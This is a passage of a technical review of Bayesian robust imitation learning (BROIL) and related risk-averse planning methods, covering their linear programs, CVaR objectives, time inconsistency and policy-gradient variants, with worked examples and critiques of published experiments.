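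Once the solver has found u, dividing each entry by the total for its state gives the policy. If the policy never visits a state, the division is zero by zero, and u doesn't determine which action to take there. Ruan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every state has a positive starting probability.

The baseline-regret version replaces Rᵢ·u with Rᵢ·u − cᵢ, where cᵢ is the demonstrator's return under hypothesis i. Each cᵢ is a constant because it doesn't depend on the new policy, so the program stays the same size.

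### Why the program is easy to solve

Each return Rᵢ·u is linear in u, and each shortfall is convex. Subtracting convex terms from a linear one gives a concave objective, so any local maximum is global. The objective has this form because the posterior is fixed. If the agent could learn about the reward while acting, the probabilities pᵢ would depend on where it went.

The choice of unknowns also matters. The return is generally not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because an action also affects which states the agent visits later. For example, if the agent must go left twice to reach a prize, and goes left with probability q each time, it gets the prize with probability q². Occupancy vectors avoid this problem, since the average of two valid vectors is also valid.

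It also helps that only the reward is uncertain, not the transitions. If the transition probabilities were uncertain, each hypothesis about them would need its own occupancy vector, and requiring all these vectors to come from the same policy would multiply one unknown by another. Ruan and colleagues extend their model to sampled transition probabilities, but their reformulation for a solver covers only policies that take a single fixed action in each state, and it still needs yes-or-no variables.

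BROIL does not need rewards to be linear in known features, though one peer reviewer of the paper thought it did and doubted that real rewards would be linear. The derivation never uses features. It only requires the return to be linear in u, so each Rᵢ can be any list of rewards, including the outputs of a neural network. Features matter for inferring the posterior, and they make it easier to estimate the demonstrator's return from recorded trajectories.

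With a single known reward function, there is always an optimal policy that never randomises. BROIL's optimal policy may need to randomise, because blending two risky options can reduce the worst losses. Tossing a coin between two shortcuts improved the CVaR earlier for this reason. Counting constraints shows that if k hypotheses have a return exactly equal to σ, a solution at a corner of the feasible region uses at most k − 1 actions beyond one per visited state. The agent mixes actions to balance hypotheses against each other at the edge of the tail. Similarly, the weighted coin in the running example minimised maximum regret by equalising the regret under H1 and H2.

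Ruan and colleagues note that randomised policies may be unworkable in some areas of medicine, and that they can be hard to evaluate after deployment and hard to reproduce. Requiring a single action in each state would add yes-or-no variables to BROIL's program, which can make it take far longer to solve.

### Replacing machine parts

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, on a standard factory machine maintenance problem. A machine passes through four states as it ages. In each state, the operator either replaces parts or does nothing. Replacement is expensive, and its cost follows a normal distribution. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but its cost follows a gamma distribution with a long tail of very high values. This tail gets longer as the machine ages. The discount factor is 0.95, and the machine is equally likely to start in any state.

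They drew 2,000 reward functions from these distributions and solved the linear program at α = 0.99 for a range of λ. At λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average in every state. As λ falls, the policy replaces parts some of the time. At λ = 0, where the objective is CVaR alone, it randomises in the second and third states and always replaces parts in the fourth. Brown and colleagues report that the cautious policies give up a small amount of expected return for a large improvement in CVaR.

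At α = 0.99, the tail consists of the worst 20 of the 2,000 samples, so a few extreme draws strongly influence the policy. A policy chosen for its results on a particular sample also tends to do better on that sample than on a fresh one. Ruan and colleagues raise the same concern about planning with average rewards estimated from small samples. The problem is worse for a tail, which contains only a small part of the data. Brown and colleagues don't say whether they measured the improvement on fresh samples. Checking this would have been easy, since drawing another 2,000 reward functions from known distributions takes almost no time.

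### An ambiguous demonstration

The other experiment uses the grid described earlier, in which the demonstrator reaches the exit through white cells only. The exit is in the bottom right corner, moves are deterministic and the discount factor is again 0.95. The single demonstration suggests that white is better than red and that reaching the exit is good, but it doesn't cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and planned with α = 0.95.

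"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" compares BROIL with two earlier methods, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and a modified version of the worst-case linear program from Syed and colleagues.

| Method | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| BROIL, plain return, λ = 0 | takes a short cut through one red cell on the far right |
| BROIL, baseline regret, λ = 0 | avoids red cells completely |
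| BROIL, baseline regret, larger λ | becomes more willing to cross red cells |
| BROIL, λ = 1 | takes a short cut through red cells |
| Worst-case method | avoids red cells, but moves erratically and doesn't always leave quickly |
| Maximum-entropy method | moves erratically, sometimes through red cells and sometimes away from the exit |

Subtracting the demonstrator's return changes the tail of the distribution but not how policies rank by mean. The plain-return and baseline-regret versions therefore coincide at λ = 1, where only the mean counts, and differ at λ = 0, where only the tail counts.

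To compare the methods, Brown and colleagues computed each policy's return under every posterior sample and sorted the results from worst to best. Another reviewer liked this design because it doesn't depend on choosing one reward function as the true one. Both versions of BROIL clearly outperformed the other methods. BROIL was better on both the mean and the CVaR of baseline regret.

The drawback of this comparison is that BROIL could hardly have done worse than the other methods, because its linear program finds the policy with the best possible blend of mean and CVaR over the posterior samples. Varying λ therefore traces out the best combinations that any policy could achieve on those samples. Methods with other objectives can at most match them. The plots show how far the other methods fall short on BROIL's own objective, but finding out which policy the demonstrator would prefer would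 require a known true reward or a person to judge the results.

The worst-case method was also at a disadvantage. The original method requires the user to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad, so that every weight can be non-negative. Brown and colleagues didn't want to assume this, so they allowed weights of either sign with absolute values summing to at most one. An adversary can then penalise any departure from the demonstrator's feature totals, so spending less time on white cells counts against the policy as much as spending more. As a result, the worst-case margin over the demonstrator can never be above zero, and it reaches zero only if the policy matches every total exactly. The original method could improve on a poor demonstrator, but this version can only try to copy the demonstrator, which explains why it doesn't always leave the grid quickly.

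Similarly, the maximum-entropy method is designed to reproduce the demonstrator's feature totals while keeping its actions as random as possible, so we should expect erratic movement. Planning in the ordinary way for the reward function it infers would probably have produced a stronger competitor.

If errors in the posterior samples change every policy's return by at most ε under each hypothesis, the soft-robust objective also changes by at most ε, because both the mean and CVaR are monotone and translation-invariant. The chosen policy's objective value is then within 2ε of the best possible. Missing a region of reward functions entirely is more serious. If the random walk never reaches the region, the program has no constraints for it, and the policy may do arbitrarily badly there. Even if the walk does reach it, the 100 samples in the tail at α = 0.95 are correlated, so they can be only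 as informative as far fewer independent ones.

### How the program grows

With S states, A actions and N hypotheses, the program has SA + N + 1 unknowns, namely the entries of u, the zᵢ and σ. It has S flow constraints and N constraints for the hypotheses, apart from non-negativity. For a grid of 3,600 cells with four moves and 2,000 hypotheses, the program has 16,401 unknowns and 5,600 constraints.

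These totals understate the work, because some constraints involve many more numbers than others. A flow constraint is short if only a few states lead to each state, as in a grid, but a constraint for a hypothesis contains a reward for every state and action. In this example, the 2,000 hypotheses contribute 28.8 million rewards. If the rewards are weighted sums of features, we can shrink the program by adding the policy's feature totals as extra unknowns, so that each hypothesis needs only one weight per feature. With ten features, the 28.8 million numbers fall to about 164,000, most of which define the feature totals.

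All four reviewers wanted a clearer picture of how BROIL performs on larger or more complex problems. One complained that readers had to guess from general knowledge of linear programming, and suggested testing larger planning problems with a hand-written distribution over rewards, which would avoid the computation needed to infer one. In similar tests in the published appendix, Brown and colleagues enlarged the machine problem by increasing either the number of states, with 200 hypotheses, or the number of hypotheses, with 100 states. They conclude that BROIL can easily handle thousands of states and thousands of reward functions, but they did not make both numbers large at once in these tests.

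Brown, Niekum and Petrik also ran BROIL on a grid of 60 by 60 cells, or 3,600 states. The linear program took 119 seconds on average on a laptop, using the standard solver in SciPy, a free scientific library. That time excludes drawing the posterior samples, which can take far longer. They don't state the number of hypotheses, but they have published the code for the test.

Brown and colleagues contrast their two minutes with a CVaR method that takes two hours on a grid of similar size. The two-hour figure comes from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015), which solves a different problem. Its cost function is known exactly, and the risk comes from random movement: 5% of moves go to a random neighbouring cell and may hit one of 80 obstacles. The CVaR is the average cost over the worst runs of a single policy, so the planner has to track how much of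 the tail is still ahead at each point in a run. It does this with 21 levels of caution for each of the 3,312 states, about 70,000 combinations in all, and repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem for each combination until the values settle.

Their algorithm gives a policy for every starting state and every level of caution, while BROIL must be solved again for each setting of λ and α. BROIL also averages over chance within each hypothesis before it measures tail risk, so it doesn't protect against bad luck on a single run of the policy. The two running times therefore don't show that BROIL solves either problem faster.

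The program from Syed and colleagues is a better guide, because it has the same flow constraints and one extra constraint for each reward function. It took ten minutes on a problem with 65,536 states but only 64 reward functions, so it isn't a direct test of BROIL either. Still, it suggests that a good solver could handle well over 3,600 states.

Ruan and colleagues wrote their own algorithm for their blend of worst-case mean and worst-case VaR. It keeps three copies of the occupancy vector. One must satisfy the flow constraints, one is used in the risk term, and one must be non-negative. Each round updates the copies using explicit formulas or a simple one-dimensional search, and adjusts a penalty that pulls them together. They report that this is faster than the commercial solver MOSEK on large problems. However, their risk term describes the rewards by a mean and a covariance matrix instead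 of a list of samples. For a grid of 3,600 cells, a full covariance matrix has about 207 million entries, and the algorithm still needs to store a number for every state and action.

### When the states can't be listed

A faster solver doesn't help much with a robot arm. Suppose the arm has six joints, each described by its position and velocity. Dividing each of these 12 quantities into ten bins gives 10¹² possible states. If each motor has three settings, there are 3⁶ = 729 actions, and storing one copy of u at eight bytes per entry would take nearly six million gigabytes. The bins are still very coarse. For a joint that can turn all the way round, each position bin covers 36 degrees. Using 20 bins per quantity instead of ten would multiply the number of states by 4,096.

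The flow constraints also require the probability of every transition. In a gridworld these follow from the rules, but for a real arm someone would have to measure or model them. Dividing the states into bins makes this harder, because whether the arm crosses into the next bin depends on its position within the current one, which the bin number doesn't record. If the probabilities are wrong, the program finds the best policy for the wrong environment, and the CVaR term can't correct for this because it covers only uncertainty about the reward. Javed and colleagues say they abandoned the linear program because it requires discrete states and actions as well as known transition probabilities.

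### Approximating the occupancy vector

One could also keep the linear program and approximate its unknowns, which is called approximate linear programming. Brown and colleagues mention this as future work alongside policy gradients, but nobody seems to have published an approximate linear program for BROIL.

The closest existing method is probably the one that Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Malek (2014) describe in *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems*. They consider an agent that minimises its long-run average loss, for a single known loss function. Instead of choosing every entry of the occupancy vector separately, they write it as

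u = u₀ + Φθ

where u₀ is a known starting point (possibly zero), each column of Φ is a fixed pattern of visits across states and actions, and θ holds the weight on each pattern. With 100 patterns, the solver has to find only 100 numbers, however many states there are.

However, u must still be non-negative and satisfy the flow constraint in every state, and there may be no combination of the patterns that does so. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore allow violations but penalise them. They reduce the penalised loss by gradient steps based on randomly chosen entries, so they never have to go through all the states. To get a policy, they set any negative entries to zero and normalise as before.

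The policy's loss is provably close to the best that the patterns allow, with an error of order ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many steps. The proof assumes that every policy quickly settles into a steady distribution of visits to states, and that the computer can look up certain sums over transitions, which is practical when each state has few possible predecessors. The other algorithm solves a linear program with a random selection of the constraints, but the user has to specify in advance how much violation to tolerate at each state and action. The paper describes its experiments, on a queueing problem, as preliminary.

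Extending this to BROIL looks straightforward in principle. The return under hypothesis i becomes Rᵢ·u₀ + (ΦᵀRᵢ)·θ, which is linear in θ, so the CVaR term stays concave. But computing ΦᵀRᵢ exactly requires a sum over all states and actions, so a large problem would need sampling or patterns that are zero almost everywhere. The approximation could also hide the risks that BROIL is meant to control. If an approximate occupancy vector has zeros for lava when the policy does go there, the planner will overestimate the return under the hypotheses that penalise lava. Optimisation will tend to favour solutions with such errors, because the errors raise the estimated score.

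Other work addresses parts of the problem. *Approximate Dynamic Programming By Minimizing Distributionally Robust Bounds* (2012) replaces the set of possible occupancy frequencies with a larger and simpler set, and uses robust optimisation to protect the solution against the resulting uncertainty. That might suit a cautious planner better than a small set of patterns, but the method is for a single reward function. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) applies approximate linear programming to a problem with a constraint on risk. Its approximation leaves a manageable number of unknowns but far too many constraints. Dropping most of them can make the program unbounded, as *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes* (2017) points out.

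## Why the problem cannot be solved one step at a time

BROIL's linear program solves for the whole policy at once, so it needs a list of every state. Planners for large MDPs usually avoid this by using the Bellman equation recursively to compute each state's value from those of the states that can follow it. This works because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on what would have happened elsewhere. That independence no longer holds once the agent applies a risk criterion to its total return across reward hypotheses.

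### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose that chance takes the agent to state A or state B with equal probability. In A it can choose a risky action or a safe one, and in B it has no choice. The rewards depend on which of two hypotheses is true:

| Hypothesis | A, risky action | A, safe action | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| H2 | −6 | 0 | 10 |

Before setting off, the agent averages over chance within each hypothesis, as BROIL does. If it plans to take the risky action at A, its return is ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 under H1 and −½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 2 under H2. If it plans to take the safe action, its return is −5 under H1 and 5 under H2. The worst case is 0 with the risky action and −5 with the safe one, so the agent plans to take the risky action. That action gives a high reward under H1, which hedges against the loss at B under the same hypothesis.

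Now suppose the agent arrives at A and plans again. B no longer counts, so the worst case is −6 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, and the agent switches to the safe action. It has learned nothing about the reward, because it was equally likely to reach A under either hypothesis. Judged from the start, an agent that always switches this way has a worst case of −5 instead of 0. If the hypotheses are equally likely, its mean return also falls, from 1 to 0.

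Recursion gives the same result. It picks the safe action at A, which has a worst case of 0, and takes the worst case of −10 at B. It then averages the two to get −5 and misses the plan that guarantees 0.

The problem also arises with objectives other than the worst case. With equally likely hypotheses, an agent that maximises CVaR plans the risky action at every α, but on arrival it takes the safe one if α is above 0.2. An agent with the soft-robust objective and α of at least 0.5 departs from its plan whenever λ is below 0.75. Only the risk-neutral agent is sure to keep to its plan, because the risky action has the higher mean both at the start and on arrival.

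We can see what goes wrong by imagining an opponent who picks the hypothesis. When the agent plans from the start, the opponent must pick one hypothesis for both states. The risky plan does worst under H1, and under H1 the risky action is the right one at A. If the agent plans again at A, the opponent can switch to H2. Recursion gives the opponent even more freedom, because it allows H2 at A and H1 at B, a combination that isn't on the list of hypotheses.

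### Which criteria allow recursion

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) identifies which criteria are compatible with recursion when the rewards are known and the transition probabilities are uncertain. It considers criteria that depend only on the distribution of returns and never penalise a higher return. If the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, the recursion always holds only for the worst case and the best case. If they are redrawn at every step, it also always holds for the mean.

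Even the worst case can be optimised one step at a time only if the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. The example violates this condition because H1 and H2 link the rewards at A and B. If these rewards could vary independently, the risky plan's worst case would be −½ × 6 − ½ × 10 = −8. The agent would then prefer the safe action from the start and would have no reason to change its plan later.

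Even with independence, CVaR cannot be optimised one step at a time. Benyamine and colleagues show that a criterion can be computed recursively only if it has two properties: halving every return must halve the score, and the score of the sum of two independent returns must equal the sum of their scores. Their theorem doesn't cover uncertain rewards, but the same properties matter there because chance and discounting scale returns and add them up. Entropic risk lacks the first property and CVaR lacks the second. For example, tossing a coin to choose between two independent shortcuts has a CVaR of −6.5 at α = 0.9, but a recursion would average their separate scores and get −20.

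Uncertain rewards are in one respect easier to handle than uncertain transitions, because a risk-neutral agent can replace the rewards with their mean and plan as usual. Benyamine and colleagues give an example in which this fails for transitions. A system earns 1 at every step until it stops, and it continues each time with a fixed but unknown probability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of ½, its expected return is 1.386, but putting that value into the one-step recursion with the mean probability of ½ gives 1.347 for the same state. The recursion does not account for the fact that a system that has kept going so far probably has a high chance of continuing.

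They also report that finding the policy with the best average return over just two transition models is NP-hard. BROIL avoids this difficulty because its transitions are known, so it can be solved as a linear program. Being unable to solve it recursively matters only when that program is too large to write down.

### Keeping to the original plan

The agent can commit to the plan it made at the start, as BROIL's policy does. This requires no memory, because any behaviour, even one that depends on the past, has the same occupancy vector as some policy that depends only on the current state. But the policy is optimal only for the starting distribution used to compute it. Solving the program again mid-run from the current state can cause the same switch that happened at A.

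Commitment makes most sense for a policy that will run many times. Over 1,000 runs, about half go through each state, so the committed agent's total is around 0 under H1 and 2,000 under H2. The agent that switches gets around −5,000 or 5,000. On a single run that has already reached A, the hedge doesn't help, because if H2 is true, the agent loses 6 without earning the 10 it would have earned at B. Someone who cares about that one run has a reason to switch, although they probably should not have averaged over chance in the first place.

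### Applying the criterion at every step

Alternatively, the agent can apply the criterion at every step. It scores the last step across the hypotheses, adds that score to the reward of the step before, scores the result, and continues back to the start. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) lists time consistency and a Bellman-like recursion as advantages of such nested measures, but notes that the measures are typically hard to interpret. In the example, the nested worst case is −5, and the agent takes the safe action whether it plans from the start or on arrival.

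Nesting CVaR restores recursion by changing the problem. If the posterior stays fixed, the agent behaves as if somebody drew a new reward function at every step, and its pessimism builds up. Suppose a route crosses ten patches like the one in the running example, each independently dangerous with probability 0.1. At α = 0.9, the CVaR of the total return is about 14.6. The nested score is −200, which is the return if all ten patches are dangerous, an outcome with a probability of one in ten billion. A user could compensate by lowering α, but the right adjustment would depend on the length of the route. The per-step minimum in Lavaland is the most extreme version of this approach.

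*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a nested equation of this kind for an uncertain model of the environment. Its formulation always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, unlike BROIL, where randomising between actions can improve the score.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) offers a compromise for problems with uncertain rewards and transitions. Its algorithm stores a separate value for each sampled model in each state, rather than a single score. In each state, it picks the action with the best score under entropic risk across the models, then updates each model's value for that action. This avoids using H2 at A and H1 at B in the same calculation, but the algorithm still chooses the action at A without considering B. In the example, it takes the safe action once the degree of caution γ exceeds about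 0.065, even though the risky plan scores higher at every level of caution when evaluated from the start.

The first test of this algorithm used a gridworld with water hazards, in about 100 runs of up to 100 steps per episode. The cautious and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing only slightly in how often they fell into the water. A second test used a policy-gradient version and gave an investor up to 20 steps to decide when to buy an option. The agent was overly cautious with γ = 0.001 but behaved much like a risk-neutral one with γ = 0.01 and 0.1. Values closer to zero should have made it more risk-neutral, not less, so the experiment is weak evidence that γ controls risk as intended.

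### Bayesian risk MDPs

A nested criterion is less pessimistic if the agent learns as it goes. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, build this learning into the plan. In their model, a random event ξ at each step affects both the cost and the next state. In a warehouse, for example, ξ is the number of items that customers order. The agent knows how costs depend on ξ but not how likely each value is. This depends on an unknown parameter θ, and the agent's belief about θ is a distribution μ. After each event, Bayes' rule turns μ into a new belief μ′. The lowest achievable risk-adjusted cost from step t onwards is

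V_t(s, μ) = min_a CVaR_μ ( E[ C_t(s, a, ξ) + V_{t+1}(s′, μ′) | θ ] )

The inner expectation averages over ξ for a given θ, and the CVaR then averages over the values of θ with the highest expected costs. Because μ′ appears on the right-hand side, the plan accounts for the agent knowing more at the next step. The policy is time consistent by construction, but it now depends on the belief as well as the state.

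Lin and colleagues also compare a nested criterion with one applied once to the total cost. They conclude that the single criterion always gives the higher cost, but in their printed inequality the nested cost is at least as high. Either way, the inequality compares scores under two criteria, not the costs the resulting policies would incur.

Adding the belief to the state makes even small problems large. Lin and colleagues choose families of distributions that describe μ with a few numbers, but these numbers are continuous, so the exact method has to divide them into a fine grid. The solution can also be written as a list of functions of θ, from which the agent picks the best for its current belief. With five actions and two possible outcomes per step, the list can contain 5 functions when one step is left, 125 when two are left, and 5⁶³, or about 10⁴⁴, when six are left. Their faster algorithm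 keeps one function per action and finds the CVaR thresholds by gradient descent. Its estimate is never below the optimal cost, but there is no guarantee of how close it is.

One test is a gambling problem with six rounds and bets of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5. A win pays twice the stake, so betting is worthwhile if the probability of winning is above ⅓. The gambler starts with the results of ten past bets. Lin and colleagues repeated the test on 100 such data sets, with these average gains (and variances across data sets):

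| Method | Gain if the true probability is 0.45 | Gain if it is 0.55 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the single most likely probability | 6.30 (26.5) | 17.95 (34.2) | 0.7 s |
| Bayesian risk, exact, α = 0.4 | 8.82 (9.9) | 17.83 (8.2) | 66 s |
| Bayesian risk, approximate, α = 0.4 | 8.26 (11.4) | 17.16 (6.5) | 5 s |
| Bayesian risk, exact, α = 1 | 2.38 (7.0) | 4.25 (4.5) | 68 s |
| Robust method without nesting | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.7 s |

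With a true probability of 0.45, always betting 5 gains 10.5 on average. The gambler who relied on a single estimate always bet 5 on 60 data sets, but never bet on the other 40, where the estimate was below ⅓. The Bayesian gambler also did not bet at first on those 40, but it kept observing the results and later started to bet.

Its advantage may therefore come from learning rather than caution. Lin and colleagues didn't test a risk-neutral gambler that also learns, and in their comparison of settings, the gains fell as α rose. The gains at α = 1 are also puzzling. This setting should represent the worst case, so if the belief gives some weight to every possible probability of winning, the gambler should never bet, because no amount of evidence rules out the worst one. These gains presumably depend on how the program approximates the belief.

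In the other test, a manager restocks a warehouse six times. The warehouse holds 15 items, and demand averages about 12. The exact method at α = 0.4 had a mean cost of 81.6 and took 49 minutes. The approximation had a mean cost of 83.6 and took under four minutes. Planning for a single estimate had a mean cost of 84.4 and a much larger variance.

This kind of learning doesn't help an agent that is uncertain only about its reward and gets no feedback on it. In the A and B example, arriving at A gives no evidence for H1 or H2, so μ′ equals μ at every step. The equation then reduces to the nested criterion with a fixed posterior, and the agent takes the safe action. To benefit from the extra state, the agent would have to observe rewards or get answers from a person during the run.

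### A limited budget for pessimism

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) also lets beliefs change, but it applies CVaR to the total return instead of nesting it. Rewards are known and transitions are uncertain. The criterion covers bad luck as well as bad models because it doesn't average over chance first.

The method treats planning as a game against an adversary. If the agent is optimising for the worst 20% of outcomes, the adversary can multiply the probability of any complete sequence of events by up to 5. It can divide this budget between making bad models more likely and making bad luck more likely within each model. If it doubles the probability of one setback, it has a factor of 2.5 left for whatever follows. The agent's state includes its history and the remaining budget, so at later steps it plans against that remainder instead of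 a fresh budget. This should keep it to its original plan.

The idea of tracking the budget comes from the CVaR planner of Chow and colleagues. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that this planner's kind of recursion can choose a suboptimal policy, despite earlier claims. The analogous recursion for VaR is correct. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which agents with three different starting levels of risk reach the same state with the same remaining level, but each needs a different action. So no single policy based on the state and the remaining level can be optimal for every starting level. Rigter and colleagues extend the same recursion, so their proof that the game gives the optimal policy is doubtful. Their experiments are still informative because they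 measured returns directly over 2,000 simulated runs.

In a six-round betting game, the tree search averaged 20.1 over the worst 20% of runs and took 79 seconds per run. Recursion over all states and beliefs reached 20.8 but took nearly two and a half hours. A planner that replaced the uncertain probability of winning with its mean did well at the 20% level, but at the 3% level it averaged 0, compared with 9.98 for the tree search. With the mean of 10/11, the probability of six losses in a row is one in 1.8 million. Under the prior, it is about one in 54, because the odds might be bad in every round.

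In the larger problem, a car chose a route of up to ten steps over four types of road, each with unknown delays. Compared with a risk-neutral version of the search, the tree search raised the average return over the worst 20% of runs from 21.5 to 27.8, but lowered the mean return from 50.2 to 38.3. Each run took more than three minutes to compute, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the route. The search also has to recompute the belief at every point it examines, which rules out complex priors.

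## Policy gradients for continuous problems

Policy-gradient methods need neither a list of states nor a recursive formula for the risk criterion. They represent the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, run the policy, and change the parameters slightly in the direction that raises its score. PG-BROIL, a policy-gradient method by Javed and colleagues, lacks the linear program's guarantee of a global optimum and has to estimate returns from a limited number of runs.

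### One update, step by step

For a single known reward function, the gradient of the return v with respect to the policy's parameters is

∇v = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. A is the advantage, which measures how much more the agent can expect to earn by taking this action than by following its usual policy from that state. A step along the gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

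PG-BROIL starts with N reward hypotheses, which have probabilities p₁, …, p_N, and repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy to collect a batch of trajectories, or rollouts.
2. Add up the rewards of each rollout under every hypothesis. Averaging over rollouts gives an estimated return vᵢ for hypothesis i.
3. Find the threshold σ that maximises the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR. The formula consists of straight segments that meet at the values vᵢ, so it is enough to try those N values.
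4. Give hypothesis i the multiplier λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if vᵢ ≤ σ, and the multiplier λ otherwise.
5. For each action in the rollouts, multiply its advantage under hypothesis i by pᵢ and by the multiplier, and add up the results over all hypotheses. Use this total in place of the ordinary advantage to update the policy.

The second step takes more arithmetic than usual but no extra rollouts, because the algorithm can evaluate any reward hypothesis on states and actions it has already recorded. Javed and colleagues point out that collecting rollouts is often the bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

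At λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, the multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5/0.05 = 10.5 in the tail and 0.5 outside it. Suppose one of 20 equally likely hypotheses is in the tail. That hypothesis gets 52.5% of the weight, and the other 19 share 47.5%. An action with an advantage of 1 under those 19 and −3 under the one in the tail has an average advantage of 0.8, so a risk-neutral agent would take it more often. Its weighted total is 0.475 − 1.575 = −1.1, so PG-BROIL makes it less likely.

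Advantages are linear in the reward, so taking their weighted average across hypotheses is equivalent to averaging the reward functions with the same weights and computing a single advantage. Each update is therefore an ordinary reinforcement-learning step for the averaged reward function. At λ = 1, this function is the posterior mean and never changes. At lower λ, it depends on which hypotheses the current policy does worst under, so it can change after every batch.

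The baseline-regret version subtracts the demonstrator's return from each vᵢ before finding the threshold and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. Most of the experiments combine PG-BROIL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

### Hypotheses on the edge of the tail

The multiplier in the fourth step is correct only if the hypotheses with vᵢ ≤ σ have a total probability of exactly 1 − α. In the running example, H2 has probability 0.1. At α = 0.95, the tail should include only half of that probability, but the published rule includes all of it, so H2's weight in the CVaR term is 0.1/0.05 = 2 instead of 1.

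This can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the policy takes the shortcut with probability q, so its return is 6 + 4q under H1 and 6 − 26q under H2. Raising q increases the mean at a rate of 1 and reduces the CVaR at a rate of 26. At λ = 0.97, the soft-robust objective rises at a rate of 0.97 − 0.03 × 26 = 0.19, so the agent should take the shortcut more often. The published rule gives 0.97 − 0.03 × 52 = −0.59, so the agent takes the detour more often instead.

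A hypothesis at the threshold should get the weight that remains after counting those below it, which is 1 − P(v < σ)/(1 − α). If several hypotheses tie at the threshold, they can share this weight. Replacing "vᵢ ≤ σ" with "vᵢ < σ" would not help, because H2 is at the threshold and would then have no weight in the CVaR term.

With 2,000 equally likely samples and α = 0.95, the error is at most about 1%, because the tail holds 100 samples and the rule can include one too many. The error is larger for short lists. One of the tests below has seven equally likely hypotheses and α = 0.95, so the worst one gets a weight of (1/7)/0.05 = 2.86. If the code follows the printed formula, setting λ to 0.5 produces the trade-off that λ = 0.26 should give. The policies are still sensible compromises between mean and tail, but they are labelled with the wrong λ values.

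### Tests with a known distribution over rewards

The first three experiments skip reward inference and give the agent a distribution over reward functions to plan with. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and its reward is b times the cart's position, where b takes one of seven values from −1 to 0.2. Moving left of centre gives a positive reward on average but a negative one if b is 0.2, while staying in the centre gives zero reward for every b. Unlike CartPole, which has only a few discrete actions, the other two tasks have continuous actions.

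Pointmass is a navigation task in which a small robot moves towards a goal and can either cross grey regions or go round them. Each step costs the squared distance to the goal, and each step in a grey region adds an uncertain bonus:

| Bonus per step | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The mean bonus is +5. (The printed reward formula subtracts this quantity, which would make it a penalty, but the text clearly describes it as a bonus.) At α = 0.96, the tail contains only the −500 case, so a grey step contributes 5λ − 500(1 − λ) to the objective. This is positive only if λ is above 0.99. At lower values of λ, a robot that still crosses the grey region presumably does so because going round would lower the objective even more.

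The third task is Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a target near a red region. Entering this region brings a bonus of 2 with probability 0.8, a penalty of 2 with probability 0.1, and no change otherwise.

The agents became more cautious on all three tasks as λ fell. In CartPole and Pointmass, the CVaR rose and the mean return fell. The Pointmass robot drove straight through the grey region at high λ, but avoided it partly at λ = 0.45 and almost entirely at low λ. The Reacher arm entered the red region in fewer episodes.

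Javed and colleagues also report that λ has little or no effect on behaviour when α is 0.8 or less. This is surprising for Pointmass, where the worst 20% of cases still average −135 per grey step, so it may be truer of the other tasks.

### Trouble at λ = 0

On Pointmass, the most cautious policy, trained at λ = 0, did worse than the one trained at λ = 0.2 on both mean return and CVaR. An exact solver would find the highest possible CVaR at λ = 0, so the problem must lie in the search for a policy. Javed and colleagues suspect that the cause is the all-or-nothing rule for tail membership.

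Cautious policies often end up balancing two hypotheses against each other, so this rule is a plausible cause of the problem. Suppose the return is q under one hypothesis and 1 − q under the other. The worst-case return is highest at q = ½. The rule raises q below that point and lowers it above, and the gradient stays the same size however close q gets to ½. With a fixed step size, the agent therefore keeps overshooting.

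Tied returns may add to the problem. If the Pointmass robot avoids the grey region throughout a batch, its return is the same under all five hypotheses. Every hypothesis is then at the threshold, so the published rule puts them all in the tail, and their CVaR weights add up to 1/0.04 = 25 instead of 1. In a batch with a few grey steps, the total is 1.25. Unless the optimiser compensates, the step size changes by a factor of 20 depending on whether the robot touched the grey region.

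Entropic risk avoids both problems because its weights change smoothly and always add up to one. It replaces the tail multiplier with

λ + (1 − λ) exp(−γvᵢ) / E[exp(−γv)]

where γ is the degree of caution. At λ = 0 and γ = 0.1, an agent that always takes the shortcut gives H2 an effective probability of 69% instead of 10%. Javed and colleagues tried this version on CartPole, Pointmass and one of the imitation tasks below, and got similar results. At low λ, the Pointmass robot clipped the edge of the grey region, which the CVaR version had avoided. They found entropic risk about as stable as CVaR on CartPole. That gives no support to their explanation, although the failure they describe was on Pointmass.

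### Learning the reward from a few comparisons

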